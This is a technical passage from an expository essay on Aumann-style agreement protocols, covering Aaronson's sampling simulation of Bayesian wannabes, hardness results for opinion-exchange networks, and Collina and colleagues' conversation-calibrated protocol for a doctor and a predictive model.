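For two parties and one question, the proven lower bound grows as log(1/ε) and the upper bound as 1/ε². The gap is large even for modest precision. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, each party must send at least 7 bits, by Proposition 3. For the upper bound, Aaronson has a version of the standard protocol in which the parties round their estimates and add a little noise. He introduced it to reduce computation, but it also gives a better guarantee on bits. It needs at most 2/(δε²) messages, which is 4 million here, and 19 bits are enough for each. The total is at most 76 million bits, compared with about 12 billion for the three-word protocol.

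With ε = δ = 0.1, the rounded protocol needs at most 2,000 messages of 12 bits, or 24,000 bits in total, while the three-word protocol could need 6 million. The rounded protocol is therefore guaranteed to use fewer bits than a full exchange of evidence once each party has more than about 12,000 bits, which is less than a page of text.

Aaronson asked whether some case forces every protocol to use on the order of 1/ε or 1/ε² bits, and whether the number of messages has to grow as δ shrinks. No later work seems to narrow the gap. Neyman gives a bound on the order of 1/ε bits for a slightly modified three-word protocol. This is the same bound in different units, because his ε is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the estimates. Collina and colleagues still cited 1/(δε²) in 2024 as the number of messages for two Bayesians. The lower bounds in Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI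 Alignment* (2025) cover many agents and objectives, but for two agents and one objective they again grow only as log(1/ε).

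## The cost of simulating the other party's reasoning

The bounds on messages and bits assume that Alice and Bob have unlimited time to think. To interpret Bob's announcement, Alice has to work out what he would have announced for every string of bits he might hold. Each of those announcements is an average over all the strings she might hold. As Aaronson remarks, a short conversation has little relevance to the real world if the messages take billions of years to calculate.

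### Agents who would like to be Bayesian

Hanson had already studied people with limited computing power in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) describe a Bayesian wannabe as someone who can imagine being a Bayesian and wants her estimates to be as close as possible to those she would have if she were one. Her actual estimate is the Bayesian estimate plus an error.

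Because of these errors, two wannabes can disagree even if they have the same prior and the same evidence. Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, gives the example of two people who want to know what a gold coin is worth. They agree on its dimensions and on the price of gold, but they use different approximations of π, and neither is willing to calculate π more exactly. Both know they disagree about the coin's value, and no further evidence about the coin would help.

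Hanson's theorem concerns Bayesian wannabes, agents who try to reason as Bayesians but have limited computation. Suppose two wannabes with a common prior are well aware that they disagree about some quantity. Suppose they also agree that their estimates meet a few easily checked conditions, such as each having corrected for any overall bias she can see in her own estimates. The theorem implies that they must also disagree about how far one party's estimates are off on average. That average is the same in every state of the world, so private evidence has no bearing on it. Hanson concludes that such disagreements come from differences in priors or computation, not information.

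Aaronson points out that the theorem provides no protocol for the wannabes to reach agreement about f, even if they agree about everything that is the same in all states, and he set out to find one.

### What counts as an honest agreement

Alice and Bob could agree without any computation by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3. Aaronson considers this case contrived. One of them could just as well have said 2/3, and then no message would bring them closer together. He asks whether Bayesian wannabes will agree after making a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians would.

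He doesn't specify the least effort that would qualify, but he proposes a standard that he thinks is certainly high enough. Imagine a referee with unlimited computing power who knows the true state, and therefore all of Alice's and Bob's evidence, and who has a transcript of their conversation. The referee tries to tell whether the speakers were true Bayesians following a protocol or wannabes imitating them. The wannabes pass if, for every yes-or-no test that the referee might apply,

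| Pr[yes, if they are Bayesians] − Pr[yes, if they are wannabes] | ≤ ζ,

where ζ can be as small as we like, say 0.00001. Both probabilities are averages over all states, weighted by the prior. Aaronson compares this standard to Alan Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

If the referee can't tell the wannabes from true Bayesians, Alice can't tell from Bob's messages which he is either, because the referee knows at least as much about him as she does. Even if Alice were a true Bayesian and knew that Bob was not, her messages would be practically the same, because knowing this would hardly change what she expects him to say.

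The standard also ensures that the wannabes' announcements converge. The referee can test whether two successive announcements are far apart. If Bayesians' announcements are far apart with probability 5 percent, wannabes' announcements are far apart with probability at most 5.001 percent when ζ is 0.00001. But because the test averages over the prior, wannabes can pass it and still reason badly in states that are very improbable under the prior.

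### What the agents must be able to do

Aaronson assumes that the wannabes can calculate f for any given state and can sample from the initial posterior that either party would have with any given evidence. Sampling means drawing a possible state at random, with the probability that the posterior gives it. Aaronson treats each ability as a subroutine and measures how much computation a conversation takes by counting the agents' calls to these subroutines. He would like the subroutines to be very fast, since people forming an opinion seem to go straight to the relevant facts instead of reviewing everything they know in order. His proof works with approximate versions of both.

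He argues that without these abilities the agents could hardly form an estimate even before they started talking. That assumption is reasonable, but it excludes some questions. Suppose Alice holds two large prime numbers and Bob holds their product. Anyone can generate such inputs, but Bob would have to factor the product to sample the primes that Alice might hold. Nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

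Aaronson considers one part of the sampling assumption debatable, namely that Alice can sample from Bob's posterior and Bob from hers. But he points out that the model already assumes that each knows the other's partition. If Alice knows as well as Bob does which states Bob would think possible, Aaronson sees no particular reason why she couldn't sample from them equally well. He adds that people do something similar whenever they try to figure out what someone else might be thinking.

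The step from knowing to sampling in this reply is too quick. The model gives Alice knowledge of Bob's partition without any calculation, but sampling requires calculation, and Bob may be far better equipped for it. In Collina and colleagues' example of a doctor and a predictive model, the doctor would have to imagine a complete set of training data, then draw at random what someone in her position might feel when touching this patient, given those data. She needs the predictive model because it can draw conclusions from large amounts of data. Two doctors with similar training would come much closer to meeting the assumption.

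### Why the messages need noise

Sampling helps because its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of possible states, just as a poll of 10,000 voters is about equally accurate in a large country and a small one. If Alice draws 10,000 states from her posterior and averages f over them, the result will usually be within 0.01 of her exact expectation.

In the protocols for ideal Bayesians, however, the referee would catch her. In the standard protocol she announces her exact expectation, so any sampling error would show. In the three-word protocol, the error can show when her estimate is near a threshold. Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above that of Charlie, the imaginary listener. If her exact estimate is only a millionth above that threshold, a true Bayesian would always say "high", but a wannabe with too few samples would often say "medium". She would need about 250 billion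 samples to reduce her typical error to a millionth. Aaronson calls this a knife-edge, and he can construct cases where Alice's estimate is exponentially close to the threshold in most states.

To make the protocol less sensitive to small differences in estimates, Aaronson has everyone, including true Bayesians, add random noise to their announcements. He calls this rounded protocol the smoothed standard protocol, and it needs at most 2/(δε²) messages. The noise is at most w in size, where w is between ε/50 and ε/40. Alice rounds her estimate to a multiple of some small unit, then adds j units with probability (L − |j|)/L², where j ranges from −L to L and L is the number of units in w.

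With ε = 0.1, for example, the unit can be 1/2048 and L can be 5. Alice then announces her rounded estimate with probability 20 percent. She announces each value one unit above or below it with probability 16 percent, and the probability for each value falls to 12, 8 and 4 percent at distances of two, three and four units. The probabilities form a triangle when plotted.

Aaronson uses a much finer unit for the simulation. If Alice's sampling error is a hundredth of w, it changes the probability of a "yes" on any test of that message by only about 1 percentage point. The noise hardly delays agreement, because whenever two Bayesians disagree by more than ε, the next message still moves Charlie's estimate by at least 0.8ε.

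### Alice imagines Bob imagining Alice

For the first message, Alice only has to average f over her samples and add noise. Bob then has to take her message into account, which is harder. He can sample the states he thought possible before the conversation, but Aaronson doesn't assume he can sample only those that fit what Alice said. So Bob samples from his original posterior and weights each sample by how well it fits her message.

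For each sampled state, Bob estimates what Alice would have thought there by sampling from the posterior she would have had. If that estimate differs from her announcement by d, the state gets the weight 1 − d/w, or zero if d is greater than w. Suppose w is 0.05, Alice has announced 0.62, and Bob has drawn three states.

| State | Alice's estimate in that state | Weight | Value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
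| 1 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weights raise Bob's estimate from about 0.57 to (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3)/1.2, or 0.7. He adds noise to this number and announces it.

Because the noise is triangular, a small error in Bob's figure for Alice's estimate in a given state changes that state's weight only a little. If the noise were uniform between −w and w, the weight would drop from full to zero at the edge, and a small error could decide whether a state counted at all. Aaronson could not make the simulation work with uniform noise. Bell-shaped noise would work, as triangular noise does, but is harder to analyse.

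When Bob replies, Alice has to weight her own samples. For each one, she needs the estimate Bob would have reached in that state after hearing her first message. To find it, she has to simulate which states he would have sampled and what estimate he would have attributed to her in each. Every further message adds another layer of simulated reasoning.

Aaronson has Alice build a tree of samples before the conversation starts. The root is her evidence, and its children are K states drawn from her posterior. Each of those has K children drawn from the posterior Bob would have in that state, and each of these has K children drawn from the posterior Alice would have there. The levels keep alternating until there is one for each of the R messages. Bob builds his own tree, starting from his evidence. During the conversation they recalculate the weights but draw no new samples.

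Each tree contains K + K² + … + Kᴿ samples, which is roughly Kᴿ. With 10 samples at each branching, a 3-message conversation takes 1,110 samples, and a 10-message conversation takes about 11 billion.

### How large the tree has to be

Ten samples at each branching would not fool the referee. If Alice's message had probability q from Bob's point of view, he needs about 1/q samples to find even one state in which she might have sent it. Later in the conversation, a state is useful only if it fits all the messages so far, and few states do. An error deep in the tree also distorts the weights on each level above it in turn, and at each of the R levels it can grow by a factor that is itself exponential in R. To keep the final error small enough, Aaronson needs K to be on the order of (11/w)^(R²) / ζ².

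The whole tree therefore has on the order of (11/w) to the power R³ samples, apart from a factor that depends on ζ. Since R can be as large as 2/(δε²), its cube can be as large as 8/(δ³ε⁶). With w at its minimum of ε/50, the number of subroutine calls is on the order of

exp( 8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ)/(δε²) ).

The formula doesn't contain n, so the number of calls is the same whether each party holds a thousand bits or a trillion. But even with ε = δ = 1/2, which ensures only that the two estimates will be within 1/2 of each other at least half the time, Aaronson calculates that it is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴, a number with over 11,000 digits. With ε = δ = 0.1, the number of calls has about 30 billion digits.

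Part of the excess comes from a loose bound on the number of messages. As in the standard protocol, Charlie's mean square can rise by at most 1/4, so about a quarter as many messages are enough. This divides R³ by 64 and reduces 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ to 2⁵⁷⁶, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Aaronson assumes that n is extremely large, because otherwise the agents would exchange all their evidence. But a full exchange needs almost no computation. Once Alice and Bob have sent each other their 2n bits, they know the true state, and each has to calculate f only once. The simulation saves communication, but it needs 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ subroutine calls, which is more than anyone could make. A full exchange would be quicker for any amount of evidence that people or machines could store.

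### Aaronson's two replies

Aaronson admits that his procedure isn't practical. One of his two replies is that the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem is often too slow to use, with a running time that grows as n⁴⁰, for instance, but once people know that such an algorithm exists, they can usually find a much faster one. He conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent of his procedure's running time could be reduced to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²).

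Even the best of these would leave the amount of computation exponential. If the agents needed 2^(1/(δε²)) calls, they would make 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, at ε = δ = 1/4, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ at ε = δ = 0.1. A practical simulation at ordinary precision would probably need computation that grows only polynomially in 1/δ and 1/ε. Aaronson leaves open whether such a simulation exists or can be proved impossible. He also asks whether it would help to have a compact description of the prior, such as a graphical model, which records which variables depend directly on one another. Nayebi's 2025 paper also considers agents with limited computing power.

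His other reply is that the simulation takes so much computation only because he never assumed that agents can sample states conditional on the messages. Without that assumption, they have to draw a huge number of states from their original posteriors and keep the few that fit the messages. He thinks that in practice they would have at least some ability to sample the right states directly, since they could already sample when the conversation began, and presumably they had been in conversations before.

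It is plausible that Alice could directly sample states that fit the conversation so far. She then wouldn't need a tree, and the number of samples would grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/ζ. But Aaronson wanted to prove that agents who can reason about the world before a conversation can also reason about each other's estimates during one, and this assumption already grants them much of the second ability.

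### Networks in which the calculation is hard

There is also evidence that no algorithm can make Bayesian conversation easy in general. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies a network of agents who want to know whether a statement is true. All start with a prior of 1/2. Each then receives a private signal, a single bit that makes the statement more or less likely, and the signals are independent given the answer. At every step, all the agents tell their neighbours which answer they think more likely, then update. They all know the network's shape and how reliable everyone's signal is.

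The first two announcements are easy to calculate. Each agent bases the first on its own signal alone, which reveals that signal to its neighbours, and bases the second on the combined evidence of its own and its neighbours' signals. After that, the announcements are no longer independent. If two of Alice's neighbours switch from "false" to "true" and both listen to Carol, Carol's signal alone may explain both switches, and Alice must not count it twice. In a large network, Alice may have to consider a vast number of combinations of signals that could have produced the announcements she heard.

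Hązła and colleagues prove that working out which answer an agent should announce is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A fast algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would give fast algorithms for everything in that class, and computer scientists generally believe that no such algorithm exists.

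Telling whether an agent's posterior is almost 1 or almost 0 is as hard as computing it exactly, so settling for a rough estimate doesn't help. This difficulty therefore differs from the knife-edge problem, which arises only when an estimate is very close to a threshold.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula has the form "for every choice of these variables there is a choice of those, such that for every choice of some others …, certain conditions hold". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem. Hązła and colleagues represent the variables and conditions by agents or small groups of agents, arranged so that one observer's posterior is almost 1 if the formula is true and almost 0 if it is false. If the variables come in K alternating blocks, the observer reaches this posterior at step 2K, so more rounds of conversation can encode more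 deeply nested formulas. Similarly, each message in Aaronson's simulation adds a layer to what Alice imagines about Bob.

The problem is already NP-hard at step 2, right after the easy announcements. This means it is at least as hard as finding out whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The problem is also hard if agents announce their exact probabilities instead of only "true" or "false". In that case it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways in which such conditions can hold.

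### Why the two results don't conflict

Aaronson gives his agents subroutines for sampling, but these don't explain why his agents escape this hardness, because the agents in the hard networks can also sample at the start. Their signals are independent given the answer, so before anyone speaks, an agent can easily sample what the others might have received. The hard part, as in Aaronson's simulation, is taking the announcements into account.

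One important difference is that the hardness proof is about algorithms that must give the right answer for every possible history of announcements, including those that would almost never occur, whereas Aaronson's referee judges the wannabes on average over the prior. The wannabes can therefore be completely wrong about a very unlikely history and still pass.

Aaronson's simulation is for two agents, and the computation it takes also grows extremely fast with the number of messages between them. That number doesn't depend on n, so neither does the computation. In a network, an agent with 100 neighbours hears 200 announcements in two steps. The networks in the hardness proof get larger as the formulas get longer, so the number of announcements isn't fixed. An agent who tried to interpret them all with a tree of samples would presumably need an amount of computation exponential in the size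 of the network, which is consistent with the proof.

Hązła and colleagues think their result hints at a computational explanation of why honest people disagree, since reasonable protocols might be intractable in networks. They note that Hanson's and Aaronson's positive results are about two agents and have their own caveats. The hint is weak, because a worst-case proof doesn't show that ordinary conversations are hard. Hązła and colleagues also mention a special case, with Gaussian signals and openly announced beliefs, in which the agents can do all their calculations in polynomial time.

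Aaronson concludes that computation time is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, but he has shown this only in a narrow sense. If two agents can sample from each other's posteriors, the number of subroutine calls doesn't have to grow with the amount they know. He has not shown that they could finish the calculation at any useful level of precision. Collina and colleagues achieve polynomial-time protocols by dropping the requirement that the parties imitate Bayesians.

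## Calibration in place of Bayesian rationality

The proof that two Bayesians agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages requires only that each new estimate be right on average across all cases with the same values for the last two announcements. How the parties arrive at their estimates makes no difference. Collina and colleagues therefore assume a version of this property instead of Bayesian rationality.

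Collina and colleagues start from the problem that a doctor with a predictive model can usually only follow its recommendation or ignore it. Even if the model is more accurate on average, she should sometimes overrule it because of something only she has noticed. One remedy is to attach an explanation to each prediction, but Goel (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols*, points out that explanations are often complex and can mislead. Collina and colleagues want the doctor and the model to exchange predictions until they agree. Somebody has to build the model's side of this exchange from the hospital's existing model, so the method must run in a reasonable time. The assumptions about the doctor must also be weak enough that a real person might meet them.

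### One patient a day

Suppose that one patient with a sore wrist arrives each day, and a model and a doctor predict whether an X-ray will show a fracture. The outcome y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The model has the patient's records, and the doctor sees how the patient reacts when she presses on the wrist. In round 1 the model predicts y, say 0.4. In round 2 the doctor replies with her own prediction, say 0.7. They keep taking turns until a prediction differs from the previous one by less than ε. The conversation then ends, and both parties learn the outcome. Either party may use everything it has recorded about earlier days.

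The protocol involves no probability distribution, so the mix of patients may change from month to month. The theorem would hold even if an adversary who had read all the past messages chose each patient and each outcome to prevent agreement. δ is therefore the fraction of days on which the parties may fail to agree in time, rather than a probability under a shared prior.

### Right on average, given the last message

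A party is conversation-calibrated if its predictions are right on average when we group the days by its own prediction and the other party's last one. More exactly, for every round k in which the party speaks and every pair of values v and v′,

Σ (v − yₜ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days t that reached round k and on which the other party had just predicted v′ and this party replied v. The model's opening prediction doesn't reply to anything, so the condition doesn't apply to it.

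Ordinary calibration would not be enough. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 on ten days and 0.9 on another ten, and the doctor replies 0.7 every time. There are fractures on five of the first ten days and nine of the second ten. The doctor is calibrated, because 14 fractures in 20 days is 70 percent. But the fracture rates in the two groups are 0.5 and 0.9, and the model was closer than she was in both, so her replies made the predictions worse. Conversation calibration rules this out by requiring her to be right on average after the model predicts 0.4 and also after it predicts 0.9.

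In Goel's illustration of the condition, the person speaks first. On day 1 the person predicts 22 percent and the model replies 49 percent. On day 3 the person predicts 25 percent and the model replies 52 percent. The day 1 conversation ends at 92 percent and the day 3 conversation at 27 percent. If the model is conversation-calibrated, the outcome on days that begin like these should average about 50 percent. On day 2 the person also starts low, at 23 percent, but the model replies 25 percent, so that day belongs to a different group.

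The grouping ignores everything before the last message. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation, but that is a far harder condition to learn or check. If each prediction is rounded to one of ten values, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five messages, and most of them would turn up too rarely for anyone to compare predictions with outcomes. There are only ten possible last messages. If the days are independent draws from some distribution, the condition fits on one line. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, write it in a form that, for a yes-or-no outcome, amounts to

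Pr[ y = 1 | pₖ, pₖ₋₁ ] = pₖ,

where pₖ is the prediction in round k.

### Why every round reduces the error

Suppose that on ten days the model predicts 0.4, the doctor replies 0.7, and the outcomes average 0.7. The squared error of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome.

| Outcome | Days | Squared error of 0.4, per day | Squared error of 0.7, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture (1) | 7 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
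| No fracture (0) | 3 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Total over the ten days | 10 | 3.00 | 2.10 |

The doctor's reply is worse on three of the days, but it lowers the total squared error from 3.00 to 2.10. The drop of 0.90 is ten times 0.3², the squared gap between the two predictions. In general, if the outcomes on n days average m, predicting x instead of m on all those days adds n(x − m)² to the total squared error.

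When the doctor is conversation-calibrated, her reply equals the average outcome in its group, so the same calculation applies to every group. In each group, the total squared error falls by the number of days times the squared gap between her prediction and the model's. The gap is at least ε on days that continue to another round. It is smaller on days that end in this round, but the total error in their groups still doesn't rise. Days that ended earlier keep their final prediction, so their error stays the same. Averaged over all days, the squared error falls in each round by at least ε² times the fraction of days still open after it. The model is conversation-calibrated too, so its replies have the same effect.

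As long as at least a fraction δ of the days is still open, each round lowers the average squared error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there are at most about 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. This argument is the core of Theorem 3.1. The condition can ignore the earlier messages because the argument only compares each prediction with the one just before it and adds up the improvements.

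For Bayesians, this is Aaronson's argument in another form, since the mean square of their estimates rises by exactly as much as their squared error falls. From the doctor's first reply onwards, the cap can again be lowered from 1 to 1/4, because the average squared error of calibrated predictions is never above 1/4. The average conversation is much shorter than the limit. With ε = 0.1 and perfect calibration, the average over all days is at most 28 rounds, because each open day adds at least ε² to the fall in total squared error in each round.

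The second half of Theorem 3.1 is about accuracy. If at least a fraction δ of the days reaches round k, the average squared error by then is about kε²δ lower than that of either the model's opening predictions or the doctor's first replies. Read literally, the theorem would make the doctor's first reply more accurate than itself, so the multiplier should be two or three less than k, which hardly matters in a long conversation. With ε = δ = 0.1, fifty rounds lower the average squared error by about 0.05, a fifth of the error from always predicting 0.5. The informal theorem in the paper's introduction mistakenly gives the term as k/(ε²δ), which with the same ε and δ would mean a fall of at least 1,000 in a quantity that never exceeds 1.

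The parties' final estimate can have lower error than either party's initial estimate without having the lowest error possible. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Collaborative Prediction* that the 2024 theorems leave open whether the parties reach the estimate they would get by pooling their evidence.

### Predictions that are nearly calibrated

No party can be perfectly calibrated from the first day, so the theorem has to allow for errors, and the way they are measured matters. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the days by the forecaster's prediction, adds up prediction minus outcome within each group, and sums the absolute values of these totals. It can jump when the predictions barely change. Suppose there are fractures on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster who predicts 0.5 every day has an expected calibration error of 0. If she instead predicts 0.501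 on the days with fractures and 0.499 on the others, her predictions are slightly better, but the error jumps to 49.9, because every prediction of 0.501 was followed by a fracture and no prediction of 0.499 was.

Collina and colleagues use a measure that Błasiok, Gopalan and others proposed in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). The distance to calibration is the smallest total change that would make a forecaster's predictions perfectly calibrated:

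CalDist(p, y) = min Σ |pₜ − qₜ|,

where the minimum is over all sequences q that are perfectly calibrated for the outcomes y. In the example it is at most 0.1, since moving each of the 100 predictions by 0.001 gives 0.5 every day. This is enough for the proof, because small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in squared error. Moving a calibrated sequence by a total of γ raises its total squared error by at most 3γ.

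The condition also needs some rounding. The other party might never predict exactly the same number twice, and then no group would contain more than one day. Collina and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into buckets of width g and group the days by the bucket of the other party's last prediction. The full definition has two parameters, g and an error function f. The doctor is (f, g)-conversation-calibrated if, for every even round k and every bucket i,

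CalDist(her predictions in round k, the outcomes) ≤ f(number of days),

counting only the days that reached round k and on which the model's prediction in round k − 1 fell in bucket i. The definition for the model is the same with odd rounds.

Theorem 3.1 then limits the conversation to 1/(ε²δ − β) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. If both parties have the same f and g and there are T days in all, the loss β is

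β = 6 ( g + f(gT)/(gT) ).

The first term is the loss from treating all predictions in a bucket as equal. The second is the distance to calibration per day in a bucket that gets its share of the days, gT. Narrower buckets reduce the first term but leave fewer days in each bucket, which increases the second. If β is at most half of ε²δ, the limit is 2/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε = δ = 0.1, on at least 90 percent of the days, the doctor's and the model's predictions come within 0.1 of each other after at most 2,000 rounds.

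### Making any model conversation-calibrated

Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm, Converse, that turns any fixed model into one that can respond to the doctor's predictions. In round 1, it sends the fixed model's prediction. For later rounds, it runs many small forecasters, one for each combination of a round and a bucket. If the doctor predicts 0.7 in round 2, the forecaster for round 3 and the bucket around 0.7 supplies the reply. When the outcome is known, Converse updates every forecaster it used that day.

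In each round, a day falls in only one bucket, so the forecasters don't interfere with each other. If each is nearly calibrated on its own days, the model is conversation-calibrated by definition. This result, Theorem 3.8, holds for every sequence of outcomes and however the doctor behaves, and it requires no assumptions about the fixed model.

The remaining task is to keep one forecaster nearly calibrated. In *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to calibration on the order of √T over T days, even against an adversary. Their method required solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in T. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a procedure simple enough to run by hand, which Converse uses.

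The forecaster predicts only multiples of 1/m, where m is about √T. For each value, it keeps a running total of prediction minus outcome over the days on which it predicted that value. Suppose a cheat keeps the same totals but learns each outcome before predicting. The total for 0 can never be positive and the total for 1 can never be negative, so there must be two neighbouring values where the lower one's total is zero or less and the upper one's is zero or more. The cheat predicts the lower value if the outcome is 0 and the upper value if it is 1.

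Suppose the two values are 0.3, with a total of −0.4, and 0.4, with a total of +0.2. If there is no fracture, the cheat predicts 0.3, and that value's total moves from −0.4 to −0.1. If there is a fracture, the cheat predicts 0.4, and that value's total moves from +0.2 to −0.4. The new error never has the same sign as the old total, so every total stays within 1 of zero. With m + 1 values, the cheat's expected calibration error is at most m + 1, and the distance to calibration is never larger than that.

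The real forecaster can find the same two values but can't see the outcome, so it predicts either of them. Its prediction is never more than 1/m away from the cheat's, so the differences add up to at most T/m over T days. The distance to calibration is therefore at most T/m + m + 1, which is 2√T + 1 when m is √T. This bound is 201 over 10,000 days, or about 0.02 per day, and about 0.002 per day over a million days. Nobody knows in advance how many days will fall in each bucket, so Collina and colleagues restart the procedure each time the number of days doubles, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

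All this takes polynomial time. For each reply, Converse only searches one forecaster's list of totals, whereas no computer could finish Aaronson's simulation. Neither party has to know how the other reasons or what the other might have seen.

Converse is this efficient partly because it uses the patient's records only once, when the fixed model makes its opening prediction. Every later reply depends only on what happened on earlier days when the doctor made a similar prediction in the same round. If two patients get opening predictions of 0.1 and 0.5 but the doctor replies 0.7 to both, the forecaster in round 3 treats them alike. The records therefore affect the final prediction only if the doctor takes the opening prediction into account.

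A conversation-calibrated doctor's predictions must be calibrated even among the patients for whom the model has just made the same prediction. Without this condition, the conversation can destroy information. Suppose the model's opening prediction is always exactly right, 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, and the doctor replies 0.5 every time. She is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because half of the patients have fractures. For the same reason, the forecaster in round 3 soon replies with something close to 0.5 as well. The two agree, but the average squared error has risen from 0 to about 1/4. The theorem excludes this doctor because the outcomes that follow an opening prediction of 1 average 1, not 0.5. Converse alone doesn't prevent this loss of accuracy, so the accuracy guarantee depends on the doctor as much as on the model.

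The same difficulty affects a corollary in which both parties run Converse. If the second party also opens with a fixed model, as the algorithm prescribes, nothing ensures that its first reply is calibrated given the first party's opening prediction, so the promised improvement on that prediction doesn't follow. A later condition from Collina, Gupta and their coauthors brings each party's own evidence into every round. It requires the party's replies to be at least as accurate as any rule from a chosen class, such as linear formulas, applied to that evidence.

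Whether doctors satisfy conversation calibration is an empirical question. Language models often fail to satisfy it without help. Shi and colleagues found that the probabilities these models state in words were often no more useful to a partner than a recommendation alone, until a correction removed the bias in those probabilities.

### How many days it takes

The conversations are short, but the guarantee applies only after a huge number of them. With a calibration distance of √T, the best bucket width is 1/T^(1/3), and β is then 12/T^(1/3). To bring β down to half of ε²δ, the parties need

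T ≥ (24/(ε²δ))³

days, which is on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³). With ε = δ = 0.1, this is a billion days before constants and about 14 trillion with the factor of 24. A hospital that saw 1,000 such patients a day would need about 2,700 years to reach even the smaller number. The buckets would be 1/24,000 wide, so Converse would run 24,000 separate forecasters for each of its rounds after the first. Even the factor of 24 is optimistic, since it assumes a distance of exactly √T, and the simple forecaster guarantees only about twice that.

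The number of days the theorem requires depends heavily on how fast the calibration error grows with T. If the error grows like T^α, the theorem requires on the order of (1/(ε²δ))^((2 − α)/(1 − α)) days.

| Growth of the calibration error | Days at ε = δ = 0.1, before constants |
|---|---|
| T^(2/3), from a 1998 method of Foster and Vohra for expected calibration error | 1 trillion |
| √T, from the simple forecaster | 1 billion |
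| T^(1/3), the slowest growth that could be possible | 32 million |

Collina and colleagues switched to distance to calibration because no algorithm can guarantee that expected calibration error grows as slowly as √T (first row). Qiao and Zheng proved that an adversary can always force a distance to calibration on the order of T^(1/3) (last row). A better forecaster alone could therefore reduce the billion to tens of millions at best.

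Counting the losses more carefully helps more. In every round, the proof counts losses from bucketing and imperfect calibration on all T days, although they arise only on days when the conversation is still going. If we count only those days and choose the bucket width to suit ε, the requirement drops to the order of 1/(ε⁶δ), or 10 million days before constants. That is still a great many patients for one doctor, but it would be a modest number for two automated systems that exchange predictions about online transactions.

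These numbers of days are enough for the guarantee to hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, so fewer may be enough for ordinary patients. For example, when the outcomes are independent tosses of a fair coin, Qiao and Zheng give a forecaster whose expected distance to calibration grows only like a power of log T. Collina, Gupta and their coauthors give a simpler method for cases drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution.

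Even if the number of days falls, the parties must still learn the outcome of each case before the next one starts. That is realistic when they are diagnosing from an X-ray, but not when they are predicting whether a patient will survive five years. For questions that come up only once, such as how far sea levels will rise by 2100, the argument still needs a prior. Collina and colleagues recover a guarantee for a single conversation only when both parties are Bayesians who share a correct prior.

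The guarantee of agreement is also an average over days, and the days on which the parties disagree may not be random. With δ = 0.1, the parties could disagree about every patient with a rare bone disease, if such patients made up less than a tenth of the total. They could also disagree throughout the first tenth of the days, while the forecasters are still learning. Similarly, the accuracy guarantee is only that error falls on average within each group of days on which the messages were alike. Patients with very different injuries can end up in the same group, and for some of them the final prediction may be worse than the first.

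## Agreeing on actions, on many quantities and among many parties

The doctor and the model have so far predicted one number, the chance that an X-ray will show a fracture. A real consultation may concern several possible injuries, or only the choice of treatment, and it may involve more than two parties. Collina and colleagues extend their 2024 protocol to these cases. They also use it to prove new results about Bayesians who talk only once.

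### Several quantities at once

Suppose the injury can be a sprain, a stable fracture or an unstable fracture. In each round the speaker now announces three probabilities, such as (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The outcome is also a list of three numbers, with a 1 for the actual injury and a 0 for the others. In general there are d quantities, each between 0 and 1, and the parties agree when their predictions differ by less than ε on every quantity.

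Extending conversation calibration in the obvious way, by grouping the days by the speaker's whole list and the other party's whole last list, would create too many groups, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with d, the number of quantities. If each prediction takes one of ten rounded values, there are 10ᵈ lists and 10²ᵈ pairs of lists. For ten quantities that makes 10²⁰ groups, and hardly any of them would ever contain two days.

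Collina and colleagues instead require calibration for each quantity separately. For sprains, the doctor's predictions must be right on average given her own prediction and the model's last one, regardless of what either predicted for fractures. With ten quantities this takes only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 groups. The algorithm runs Converse once for each quantity. Because the runs are independent, the three probabilities may not add up to 1.

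The proof adds up the squared errors of all the quantities, so the total can be as large as d instead of 1. On every day that is still open, the parties differ by at least ε on at least one quantity. The total falls by at least ε²δ in each round, so the parties need at most about d/(ε²δ) rounds (Theorem 4.2). With three injuries and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 3,000 rounds.

A cruder argument, which follows a single quantity, gives d²/(ε²δ). If the disagreements are spread evenly over the quantities, each quantity accounts for only 1/d of them, and its error may fall by just ε²δ/d per round. Goel sketches the proof this way, but the full proof saves a factor of d by counting the improvements in all the quantities together.

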